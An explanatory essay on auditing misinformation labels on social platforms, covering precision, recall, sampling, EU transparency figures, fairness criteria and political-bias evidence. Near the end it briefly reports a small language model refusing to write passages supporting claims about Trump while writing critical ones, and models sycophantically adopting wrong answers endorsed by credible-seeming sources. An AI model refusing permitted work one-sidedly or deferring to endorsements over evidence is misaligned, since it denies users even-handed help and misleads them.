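An operator can also work backward from a target precision. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 2% and the same recall, the software could wrongly label at most about 0.18% of accurate posts. At a base rate of 0.5%, the limit would be about 0.045%, or one in 2,200.

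Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the software handles correctly, does not reveal this problem. It rises from 98.6% at the 2% base rate to 98.9% at 0.5%, even though precision falls by more than half. Software that never labelled anything would score 98% and 99.5% at those base rates. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend precision and recall for this reason. Those two figures also measure the competing harms separately, because low precision means wrongly restricted speech and low recall means missed violations.

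The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. They may change on a live platform, because a new rumour brings new wording and new accurate posts about the same subject. The base rate also depends partly on the reference verdicts, so an operator who takes a base rate from another study also adopts that study's definition of misinformation. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of news from the 2016 US election in which the apparent share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference website supplied the verdicts.

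### Sampling a live platform

The dependable alternative is to sample the platform's own posts, which can start before any reader sees a label. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta first has new moderation software log its decisions on current posts without acting on them, and human reviewers check those decisions. After launch, Meta audits random samples of decisions made by software and by people.

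To estimate precision, the operator draws a random sample of labels and has reviewers judge the posts. If the reviewers find that 248 of 400 labels are correct, estimated precision is 62%, give or take about five percentage points. Comparing groups of users requires larger samples. The operator should save each post as it was when labeled, because some authors will edit or delete their posts after seeing the notice, and those posts may well differ from the ones that stay up.

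The five-point margin is too narrow when labels come from matching, because errors then cluster. Meta reports that it labelled over 17 million Facebook posts in the EU in the second half of 2025 based on about 120,000 fact-check articles, or roughly 140 posts per article. One bad match can mislabel thousands of posts, and a sample of 400 may miss them all or include several. A better method is to draw fact-checks at random, then draw several posts from each, and weight the results by the number of posts each fact-check labelled. Reviewers then need to verify each fact-check only once.

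The operator can also count every post equally, whether it has ten readers or a million, to estimate the typical author's risk of a wrong label. Weighting posts by views instead estimates how often readers see one. The two rates can differ widely, so it makes sense to calculate both.

Missed posts are harder to measure because they are rare among unlabelled posts. In the example with a 2% base rate, the software misses 4,000 false posts among 974,200 unlabelled ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 unlabelled posts at random should expect to find about four. Finding four is consistent with anywhere from about 1,100 to 9,900 missed posts on the platform, so the sample gives only a very rough estimate of recall, between 62% and 94%.

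Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which directs reviewers to the posts where misses are most likely. A classifier scores the unlabelled posts, and the operator divides them into groups by score, samples each group separately and scales each result up to the size of its group. If reviewers find 75 false posts among 500 drawn from the 20,000 highest-scoring ones, that group contains about 3,000 misses, and the estimate is fairly precise. The low-scoring posts also need sampling, because they probably include rumours too new for the classifier to detect, and leaving them out would overstate recall.

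### What platforms disclose

Platforms have begun to publish figures of this kind, though not for labels. In December 2025 Meta released its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, this could still mean a large number of mistakes, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

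These figures cover removals under all of Meta's policies, including those on nudity, spam and harassment. They don't measure the precision of misinformation labels, because Meta normally leaves a fact-checked post up and adds a notice. The judgements also differ, since a reviewer can usually recognise a nude photograph by looking at it but has to do research to find out whether a lead test took place.

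An operator should measure mistakes more often than once a quarter, because a bad week may barely change the quarterly average even if people's posts were wrongly removed that week. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate of mistakes held steady in the last three months of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period". Meta doesn't specify how long that was or how many posts it affected.

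Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues objected that the wording doesn't specify which measure to use or which verdicts to check the automated decisions against, so each company can choose whatever makes its system look best.

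In its August 2025 report, Meta measured error as the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta acknowledges that some reversals don't correct errors and that some errors are never reversed. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* explains that such counts can't substitute for precision because many people whose posts are wrongly blocked never appeal, and some groups appeal more readily than others. Checking whether the software was right requires people to judge a sample of posts, because a platform's records only show what the software did.

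The European Commission has since tightened the format. Reports covering the second half of 2025 had to give accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation, both overall and for each official EU language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the results for eight platforms. These are some of the overall figures:

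| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy reveals little when violations are this rare. Facebook's software was 100% accurate after rounding, yet it missed nearly half of the violations. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. A number that low may reflect an unusual way of counting, so comparing it with TikTok's or X's is risky. Meta's EU figures of 96% and 97% cover only automated moderation and a different period from its worldwide figures of 90% and 87%, so the two sets don't contradict each other.

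Compliance was uneven. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X broke the figures down by language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown.

These figures also describe moderation in general, and no large platform appears to publish an error rate for its misinformation labels. Meta's August 2025 report comes closest. In the first half of that year, Facebook demoted fact-checked posts in the EU 8,982,386 times. About 78% of these demotions were automatic, and Facebook lifted 9,303 of the total after complaints. That is 0.1%, but it includes only the errors that someone successfully complained about.

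Meta's March 2026 report under the EU's disinformation code gives no error rate for the 17 million labelled Facebook posts, and the figures in its section on appeals cover only removed posts. If 1% of the labels were wrong, 170,000 posts were mislabelled, and at 10% the number would be 1.7 million. Nothing Meta has published shows which figure is closer.

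## Testing whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

A platform can have the same overall error rate whether its false labels fall on all kinds of users or mostly on people who write in one language or support one party. To tell which is happening, an auditor has to split the posts by group and compare the error rates.

### Whose group

A single post can affect several groups. Suppose a tenants' association posts that a landlord hid a failed lead test. The association wrote the post, the landlord is its subject, other tenants read it, and a local newspaper supplied the evidence by reporting the test. Neumann and colleagues distinguish these four parties because labelling errors harm them differently.

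| Party | Errors that harm them | What to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| People who post | A false label costs them readers and credibility | False positive rate, by the author's group |
| People the post is about | A missed post leaves a false accusation standing | Recall, by the group that the posts discuss |
| People who read it | A missed post misleads them, and a false label steers them away from accurate information | Recall and precision, by the readers' group |
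| People who supply evidence | The system ignores their reports or ranks their reliable articles too low | Share of their reliable evidence that the system finds and uses |

A change that helps posters can harm readers from the same group. Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources after complaints that its labels were biased against conservatives. Neumann and colleagues point out that conservative readers then became more likely to see misinformation.

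Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated rumours spreading through a Twitter follower network, with an algorithm suggesting which ones to check. Majority communities could receive most of the benefit even when the training data represented communities equally or in proportion to their size. The gap narrowed when fact-checkers considered diversity in choosing among the algorithm's suggestions. We can't tell from a simulation how often this happens on real platforms, but the finding is a good reason to audit results as well as training data.

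Gaps between groups also compound from one stage of the system to the next. Suppose the software that picks posts for checking selects 2% of Group A's accurate posts and 4% of Group B's, and the next stage wrongly judges 10% of A's selected posts false and 20% of B's. The final false positive rates are 0.2% and 0.8%, a fourfold gap. An auditor who examined only one stage would find a twofold gap.

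### Three comparisons

An auditor can compare groups of people who post by label rate (the share of each group's posts that get a label), false positive rate (the share of its accurate posts that get a label), or precision (the share of labels on its posts that are correct).

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Groups A and B each write half of the 1,000,000 posts on the earlier platform, where 2% of posts are false. In case one, B posts more falsehoods than A, but the software has the same false positive rate for both groups. In case two, the groups post equally many falsehoods, but the software wrongly labels more of B's accurate posts. Recall is 80% for both groups in both cases.

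| | Case one: A | Case one: B | Case two: A | Case two: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Right labels | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong labels | 4,950 | 4,850 | 2,450 | 7,350 |
| Label rate | 1.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 45% | 71% | 77% | 52% |

In both cases the platform as a whole has 16,000 right labels and 9,800 wrong ones, so its overall figures can't distinguish them.

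In case one, B gets nearly twice as many labels as A, so its members may suspect bias. But an accurate post has the same 1% chance of being wrongly labeled in either group. Judged by precision, A has the stronger complaint, since more than half of its labels are wrong. In case two, an accurate post from B is three times as likely to be wrongly labeled as one from A, but the gap in label rates is smaller than in case one. A count of labels alone, which is often all that outsiders have, is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment.

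### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these measures. It is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged, with *b* again as the base rate:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, they can't have the same recall and the same false positive rate. In case one, suppose the operator wants both groups to have the platform's average precision of 62% and keeps recall at 80%. The false positive rate then has to be about 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B. Labels would be equally trustworthy for both groups, but B's truthful members would be three times as likely as A's to be wrongly labeled.

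The operator could instead equalise precision and keep both groups' false positive rates at 1%, but then recall has to differ. If A's results stay the same, B's recall has to fall from 80% to 26%, and the system would miss about 8,100 more of B's false posts. In case two the base rates are equal, so the equation does not rule out closing the gap.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the rating had about equal precision for both groups, meaning that similar shares of the defendants rated high-risk did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants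 in the data reoffended, and with that difference, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give probabilities. Applied to posts, their three conditions are:

- Among posts that the program scores as 30% likely to be false, 30% are false in each group, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
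- Accurate posts get the same average score in each group.
- False posts get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that a calibrated program can still equalise one kind of error across groups, such as missed posts, but the result is no better than randomising some of an existing program's predictions, which few operators would want to defend to the people affected.

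### Which measure fairness requires

The argument for equal false positive rates is that people who post the truth have done nothing to deserve a label, so their risk of getting one shouldn't depend on their group. The argument for equal precision or calibration is that a label should mean the same thing whoever wrote the post. Otherwise, readers have reason to take labels on one group's posts less seriously.

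*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against requiring equal error rates. It generally favours estimating each case's risk as accurately as possible and treating equal risks equally. For posts, that could mean labelling every post with at least a 90% chance of being false. If one group has more posts just above that threshold, it will probably have a different false positive rate, even though the standard is the same. Equalising the rates would require a stricter threshold for one group than for the other.

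They don't think calibration is enough either. A bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood can be calibrated and still refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas. Similarly, a program could score every post only by the website it links to. Its scores might be right on average for each group, but careful writers who link to an unreliable site, perhaps to criticise it, would get the same score as everyone else who links there.

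Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that none of the usual statistical measures, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of the argument, people in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. In Room A, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In Room B, the chances are 60% and 40%.

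Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. But in Room B the program wrongly predicts heads for 40% of the coins that land tails, compared with 10% in Room A, and its precision is 60%, compared with 90% in Room A. It has used the best possible information in the same way for everyone, so it seems odd to call it unfair to the people in Room B, whose coins are just harder to predict. A group that posts mostly about breaking news could be in a similar position.

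Both conclusions have critics. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute claims that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that equal error rates might be necessary for some of them. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also rejects calibration as a requirement, because people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfair.

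The coin example is convincing when the true odds are known, but a labelling system has to estimate them for each post. Its estimates may be worse for one group because its designers collected less data on that group or ignored its language. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of bias, and an operator can use them that way. The false positive rate measures how often the system wrongs people by labelling their accurate posts as misinformation, so a gap between groups is a reason to look for a cause. The cause determines whether the operator has treated anyone unfairly.

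For a classifier with a threshold, one test is to compare how often each group's posts are false when they score right at the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) explains that average precision can mislead because it includes the easy cases far above the threshold. If 90% of group A's posts at the threshold are false but only 70% of group B's are, the system is applying a harsher standard to group B. This test doesn't work for labels that come from matching, where the question is whether the post makes the claim that a fact-checker rated. A wrong match can't be excused as a reasonable judgment about risk, so the defence that the system treats equally risky posts alike is much weaker there.

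### Obstacles to a reliable audit

Platforms often don't know which group an author belongs to. Sometimes the group is obvious, as with a news outlet that serves a particular community, but otherwise the auditor may have to infer it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a program, trained on 60 million tweets, that estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English or one of three other categories. The program classifies the writing rather than the author, so a Black author writing standard English would probably end up in another category. Inferring someone's group can also be harmful in itself. For example, Neumann and colleagues note that inferring gender can hurt transgender people.

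Mistakes in assigning posts to groups usually make a gap look smaller. In case two, if software puts a random 20% of each group's posts in the wrong group, the measured false positive rates become 0.7% and 1.3% instead of 0.5% and 1.5%. When a post's group is hard to determine, it is better to report the post in a separate category than to leave it out, because the labelling system may struggle with the same posts.

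Biased reference verdicts are more dangerous because they can hide the gap completely. In case two, B has 7,350 wrong labels. Suppose the reviewers share the software's bias and wrongly accept 4,900 of them as correct. B's measured false positive rate falls to 0.5%, the same as A's, and its measured precision rises to 84%, higher than A's. Its base rate appears to be 3% instead of 2%. Auditors would then report that B gets more labels because it posts more misinformation, when the software and the reviewers are making the same mistake.

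An operator who relies on that explanation therefore has to defend the verdicts behind it. The operator can check them by having reviewers from both groups judge the same posts and seeing whether the difference in base rates depends on who is judging.

The sample also has to be large enough. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for this. For two false positive rates *f* and *g*, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with the usual 5% significance level, needs about this many accurate posts from each group:

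7.85 × [*f*(1 − *f*) + *g*(1 − *g*)] / (*f* − *g*)²

Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 accurate posts per group. The larger gap in case two, 0.5% against 1.5%, takes about 1,550. Singh and colleagues also let auditors set a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept. Showing that the gap between 1% and 1.5% exceeds a tolerance of a quarter of a percentage point takes about 31,000 accurate posts per group, four times as many as detecting the gap alone.

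Operators can use far smaller samples, because their logs already show how many labels each group received and reviewers only have to find out what share of those labels is wrong. In case two, reviewing a random 400 labels from each group would give false positive rates of about 0.5% and 1.5%, with margins of error under 0.2 percentage points. Even distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 1.5% would take only about 130 labels per group, if the other figures are as in case two. The number rises when errors cluster, as they do with matching. This method can't measure recall, because missed posts have no labels to sample.

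Outsiders rarely have those logs, but if they can submit posts to the system, they can choose each test post based on the earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) found that this approach reached a given accuracy with substantially fewer queries than ordinary sampling.

### Reading the result

A large gap in error rates can mean little when it is based on only a few clips. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt MTikGuard, a published program that flags harmful TikTok videos, and tested it on 790 clips in Vietnamese, English or a language that the software couldn't identify. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips in the unidentified group (17%) and 4 of the 46 in English (9%), a gap of 8 percentage points. If it had flagged one fewer clip in the unidentified group, the two rates would have been almost the same.

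The gap wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the program is fair. Subasi and Chudziak estimated that their test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The true rate for the unidentified group could have been anywhere from 5% to 45%. An operator who wants to claim equal treatment has to show that the gap is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. Failing to find a significant gap isn't enough, because a small enough sample will almost guarantee that result.

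Comparing many groups can make chance differences look like bias. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs will look significant by chance even if the system treats everyone alike. Subasi and Chudziak used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows. With 45 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.001 to count as significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) offers a test of label rates for small groups, including combinations such as older women who write in one dialect. The test adjusts to group size instead of treating any gap above a fixed number of points as unfair.

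Testing earlier stages can help because every clip passes through the step that prepares its text, while false positive rates use only the accurate posts. MTikGuard uses only the first 64 word pieces of speech and on-screen text, and Vietnamese words split into more pieces than English words. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the typical English clip 76%, a difference that narrowly passed the corrected test. Subasi and Chudziak didn't show that this changed any decision, but an operator could check by raising the limit.

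### Paired tests

An audit of real posts compares groups that write about different things. A paired test removes that difference by submitting two versions of the same post that differ only in the speaker, the dialect or the language. If the verdict changes, the change in wording or attribution must have caused it, provided the system gives identical posts the same verdict.

Suppose an auditor writes each of 1,000 accurate posts in two dialects, A and B. The system labels 30 posts only in dialect B and 12 only in dialect A. The auditor compares these two counts because posts that get the same result in both versions don't show a difference between the dialects. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in about one in a hundred tests. The system is more likely to label a post in dialect B by 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

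Testing for dialect bias is hard because translating a post into another dialect can also change its meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether language models judge a post's sentiment differently in African American English and standard American English. To control for changes caused by translation, the researchers also translated posts into the other dialect and back, and excluded those where the round trip alone changed the model's answer. Among the remaining posts, switching the dialect still changed the predicted sentiment in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Judging sentiment differs from judging truth, but the same control would work for a language model fact-checker.

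Matching software needs its own test, because it may fail to connect a rewritten claim to the right fact-check. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite claims in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois, and a second model to reject rewrites that changed the claim. On one dataset, rewriting in Jamaican Patois lowered an older search model's score by 11.4 points on a 100-point measure of how highly it ranked the right fact-check, and a newer model's by 0.2. Such a failure would probably cause the system to miss a post that should be labeled, which most directly harms people who read Patois.

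Changing the speaker requires more judgement, because who makes a claim can be legitimate evidence about whether it is true. A water company knows more about its own lead test than an anonymous account does. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a question and a wrong answer fixed and changed only who endorsed the answer. Language models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believed it. To test for group bias, the auditor should therefore swap speakers who are equally well placed to know, such as two residents whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

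*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to people who supply evidence. Its test, TrustSwap, changes each source's reliability rating but not the source's name or text. In one example, about whether people at a funeral had practised social distancing, raising a rating reversed the verdict. A local outlet with no rating could therefore lose influence even if its reporting is good.

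Paired tests can also explain a gap found in an ordinary audit. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers used identical sentences and changed only the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the audit included only for some groups.

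The original gap is still harmful, because people who use those words among themselves get flagged for it. A paired test misses any harm that comes from what a group talks about. When Facebook labelled accurate posts about the fire at the Kyiv monastery, changing the authors' names would probably have made no difference, because the labels seem to have depended on the subject. But Ukrainians were far more likely than most people to post about the fire, so a paired test could have shown no bias while an audit of real posts showed a large gap.

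## Evidence on political groups

When Elon Musk dropped fact-checkers from X and Mark Zuckerberg dropped them from Meta's US platforms, both said the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. They could be right that accurate posts from the right are wrongly labeled as misinformation more often than accurate posts from the left. But Republicans would also get more labels if they posted more falsehoods, even if the system made mistakes equally often for both sides, and it could be true both that they post more falsehoods and that the system is biased against them.

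Researchers have mostly studied how much misinformation each side posts. They have much less evidence on how often each side gets a false label.

### Unequal suspensions

MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study that Mohsen Mosleh and four co-authors published in Nature. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the US election in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

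The researchers also looked at the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. Because critics could object that fact-checkers lean left, the researchers also had politically balanced panels of ordinary people rate the same sites, and found a similar gap. The gap remained even when all the raters were Republicans, according to MIT Sloan.

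So a platform that penalised people for sharing low-quality news, and ignored their politics, would have penalised more of the Trump group. Iyer (2024) notes in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* that the researchers also had survey data from 16 countries, in which conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, cautions that its Twitter users don't represent Americans in general.

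The study is good but indirect evidence that the two groups shared misinformation at different rates, because an untrustworthy site can publish an accurate article. It doesn't measure false labels, since Twitter could suspend an account for reasons unrelated to misinformation and the researchers didn't check whether each suspension was deserved. If Twitter had wrongly suspended 1% of the Biden group and 3% of the Trump group, the suspension figures and link counts could have been the same. The researchers argue that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, and they accept that their analysis doesn't rule it out.

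### Who receives Community Notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used the verdicts of X's own users instead of those of fact-checkers. They collected English-language Community Notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred the party of each post's author, mostly from the accounts the author followed.

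| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 (60%) | about 87,200 (40%) |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 (70%) | 5,911 (30%) |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |

X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so the researchers treated a note rated helpful as a sign that the post was misleading. By that measure, Republicans had 2.3 times as many misleading posts as Democrats. Their share of these posts was highest on health, at 82%, and lowest on the economy, at 64%. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference, because Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 English posts.

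Notes on Republicans' posts made up a larger share of helpful Community Notes than of proposed ones. Renault and colleagues cite this as evidence against the possibility that most contributors are Democrats who look for Republican mistakes, because the need for cross-party agreement should then make the Republican share smaller among helpful notes. This is a reasonable argument, but Republican contributors who proposed many weak notes on Democrats would produce the same pattern. For instance, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 became helpful.

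Widely seen posts probably attract more notes, so if Republicans' posts reach larger audiences on X, more of them will get helpful notes even if both sides post equally many falsehoods. More importantly, the study treats the labelling system's own decisions as correct, so an accurate post counts as misleading if raters from both parties approve a mistaken note on it. The 2.3 figure therefore can't show whether false labels affect Republicans more.

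### Partisan raters and AI writers

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on Community Notes, cites a finding that contributors judge political opponents' posts more negatively and tend to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings. They scored each rater's leaning by which party's posts the rater tended to defend. The average rater leaned slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth were more polarised and mostly leaned Republican. This score mixes partisanship with accuracy, because if Republicans do post more falsehoods, a fair-minded rater will approve more notes against them and be scored as leaning Democratic. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a core of very active Democrats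 produces the surplus of notes on Republicans.

A few very active raters can affect whether thousands of notes appear. When Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer appeared. The simulation doesn't show which party's posts those notes were on.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. They estimated that, on a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes far more often than people did, which may partly explain the difference, but Li and Bakker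 didn't test this.

Critical raters marked the AI notes as "incorrect" about as often as the human ones. They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37%, against 26% for human notes), often because the software had treated a joke, satire or opinion as a factual claim. If displayed, such a note would be a false label. Li and Bakker grouped the raters by politics, but not the people whose posts received the notes, so their results can't show which side's posts would get more of these false labels.

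### One rating for a whole publisher

Testing whether software makes more mistakes about one political side requires articles with known verdicts. The easiest way to get them is to rate each publisher and give all its articles the same verdict. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022) did this in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, using 102,000 articles from 24 publishers. They took credibility ratings from NewsGuard and political leanings from BuzzFeed, then trained five kinds of classifier to tell "real" articles from "fake" ones.

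The best of the five classifiers was 87.0% accurate on articles from left-leaning publishers and 88.3% accurate on those from right-leaning publishers, and none had an accuracy gap of more than 4 percentage points. But the classifiers were 16 to 25 points less likely to label right-leaning articles "real" than left-leaning ones.

Most of that difference was already in the ratings. In Park and colleagues' article counts, NewsGuard's ratings classified about 71% of the left-leaning articles and 39% of the right-leaning ones as real, a gap of 32 points. Two sites, the Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied 87% of the right-leaning "fake" articles. If those two ratings were a poor guide to the sites' individual articles, much of the apparent difference between left and right was unreliable.

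In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (2023), Park, Mergerson and colleagues went on to check individual articles. They drew 1,000 articles from February 2018, with 250 from each combination of left or right and reliable or unreliable publisher. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, judged each article's leaning and checked its claims. They set aside articles that were neutral, unverifiable or not about US politics. Of the remaining 706, they rated 516 mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. The researchers counted the last two categories as fake.

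The table compares the two methods for the 662 articles whose publishers had a left or right rating.

| Publisher's leaning and rating | Articles | Mostly true | Mixed or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, unreliable | 210 | 142 (68%) | 68 (32%) |
| Right, unreliable | 158 | 108 (68%) | 50 (32%) |
| Left, reliable | 139 | 123 (88%) | 16 (12%) |
| Right, reliable | 155 | 99 (64%) | 56 (36%) |

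A platform that labelled everything from the unreliable publishers would have labelled 368 articles, and 250 of those labels would have been wrong. Even a bad site can publish an accurate article, such as a correct report of a vote in Congress, but the article would still be labelled because of the site's other stories. The left-leaning Bipartisan Report was rated unreliable, yet 64 of its 76 articles were mostly true, as were 62 of Breitbart's 80 and 11 of the Drudge Report's 12. In the larger dataset, 18,884 articles were labelled "fake" because of the Drudge Report's rating.

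In this sample the false labels didn't favour either side, since 68% of both the left-leaning and the right-leaning articles from unreliable publishers were accurate. Publisher ratings would have missed more misinformation from the right, since 36% of the right-leaning articles from publishers rated reliable contained a serious falsehood or distortion, compared with 12% of the left-leaning ones. These results depend heavily on which publishers were in the sample and cover only ten days of news.

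Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on the article-level verdicts. It was 81.5% accurate on left-leaning articles and 65.9% on right-leaning ones, but this gap mainly reflects different base rates, so it isn't strong evidence of bias. The coders had rated 80% of the left-leaning articles and 64% of the right-leaning ones mostly true, so a program that called every article real would have had a 16-point gap without labeling any article false. The classifier seems to have behaved much like that program, since it called articles from the two sides real at nearly the same high rate. The study doesn't give the false positive rate for each side.

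The researchers tried to remove the gaps. For the 2022 classifier, they changed borderline verdicts to "real" for right-leaning articles and "fake" for left-leaning ones. This cut the difference in "real" verdicts from 25 points to 4, but overall accuracy fell from 88% to 83%. An operator using this method would be deliberately labelling borderline articles from one side to compensate for ratings that may have been wrong. In 2023, they adjusted the classifier's data to make left- and right-leaning articles more alike, which reduced the accuracy gap to 2.4 points without lowering overall accuracy.

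Both audits used old classifiers that counted features such as words, question marks and emotional language and never checked a claim. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a language model that can search for evidence. The finding about publisher ratings depends less on the technology, because it concerns the verdicts rather than the software. Mistakes in such ratings carry over to any system that learns from them or is tested against them.

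### Language models on political claims

More recent studies test systems that do judge the claim. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that X users made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This is notable for Grok because Musk's company makes it and its fact-checks were more popular with Republicans than with Democrats.

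Yet the bots were unreliable. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that when Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers ran through its developer interface did better. With that much disagreement, the bots could be making more mistakes about one party's accurate posts than the other's, and counting their verdicts wouldn't reveal it.

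*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models did poorly without help, and web search improved them only moderately. They did far better when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which included its verdicts. The models with web search mostly cited sites with Democratic audiences, but such sites may be accurate, so this doesn't show that the models' verdicts were slanted. The test also couldn't detect a slant that the models shared with PolitiFact, because it treated PolitiFact's verdicts as the correct answers.

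The evidence a model sees can affect its verdict, but perhaps less than feared. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to write a passage supporting claims about Donald Trump, though it readily wrote critical passages on topics it refused to support. The researchers then used slanted passages to search for evidence. About half of the retrieved documents were unique to each slant, yet the overall mix of verdicts shifted by 4% at most. The choice of sources mattered more directly in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), which restricted left- and right-leaning chatbots to certain websites. Each bot's accuracy depended partly on the list of sites it could use.

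These models are a generation or more behind the best ones available in late 2026, so an operator would have to test the current model. None of the studies reports the share of each party's accurate claims that a model labels false, which is the figure needed here.

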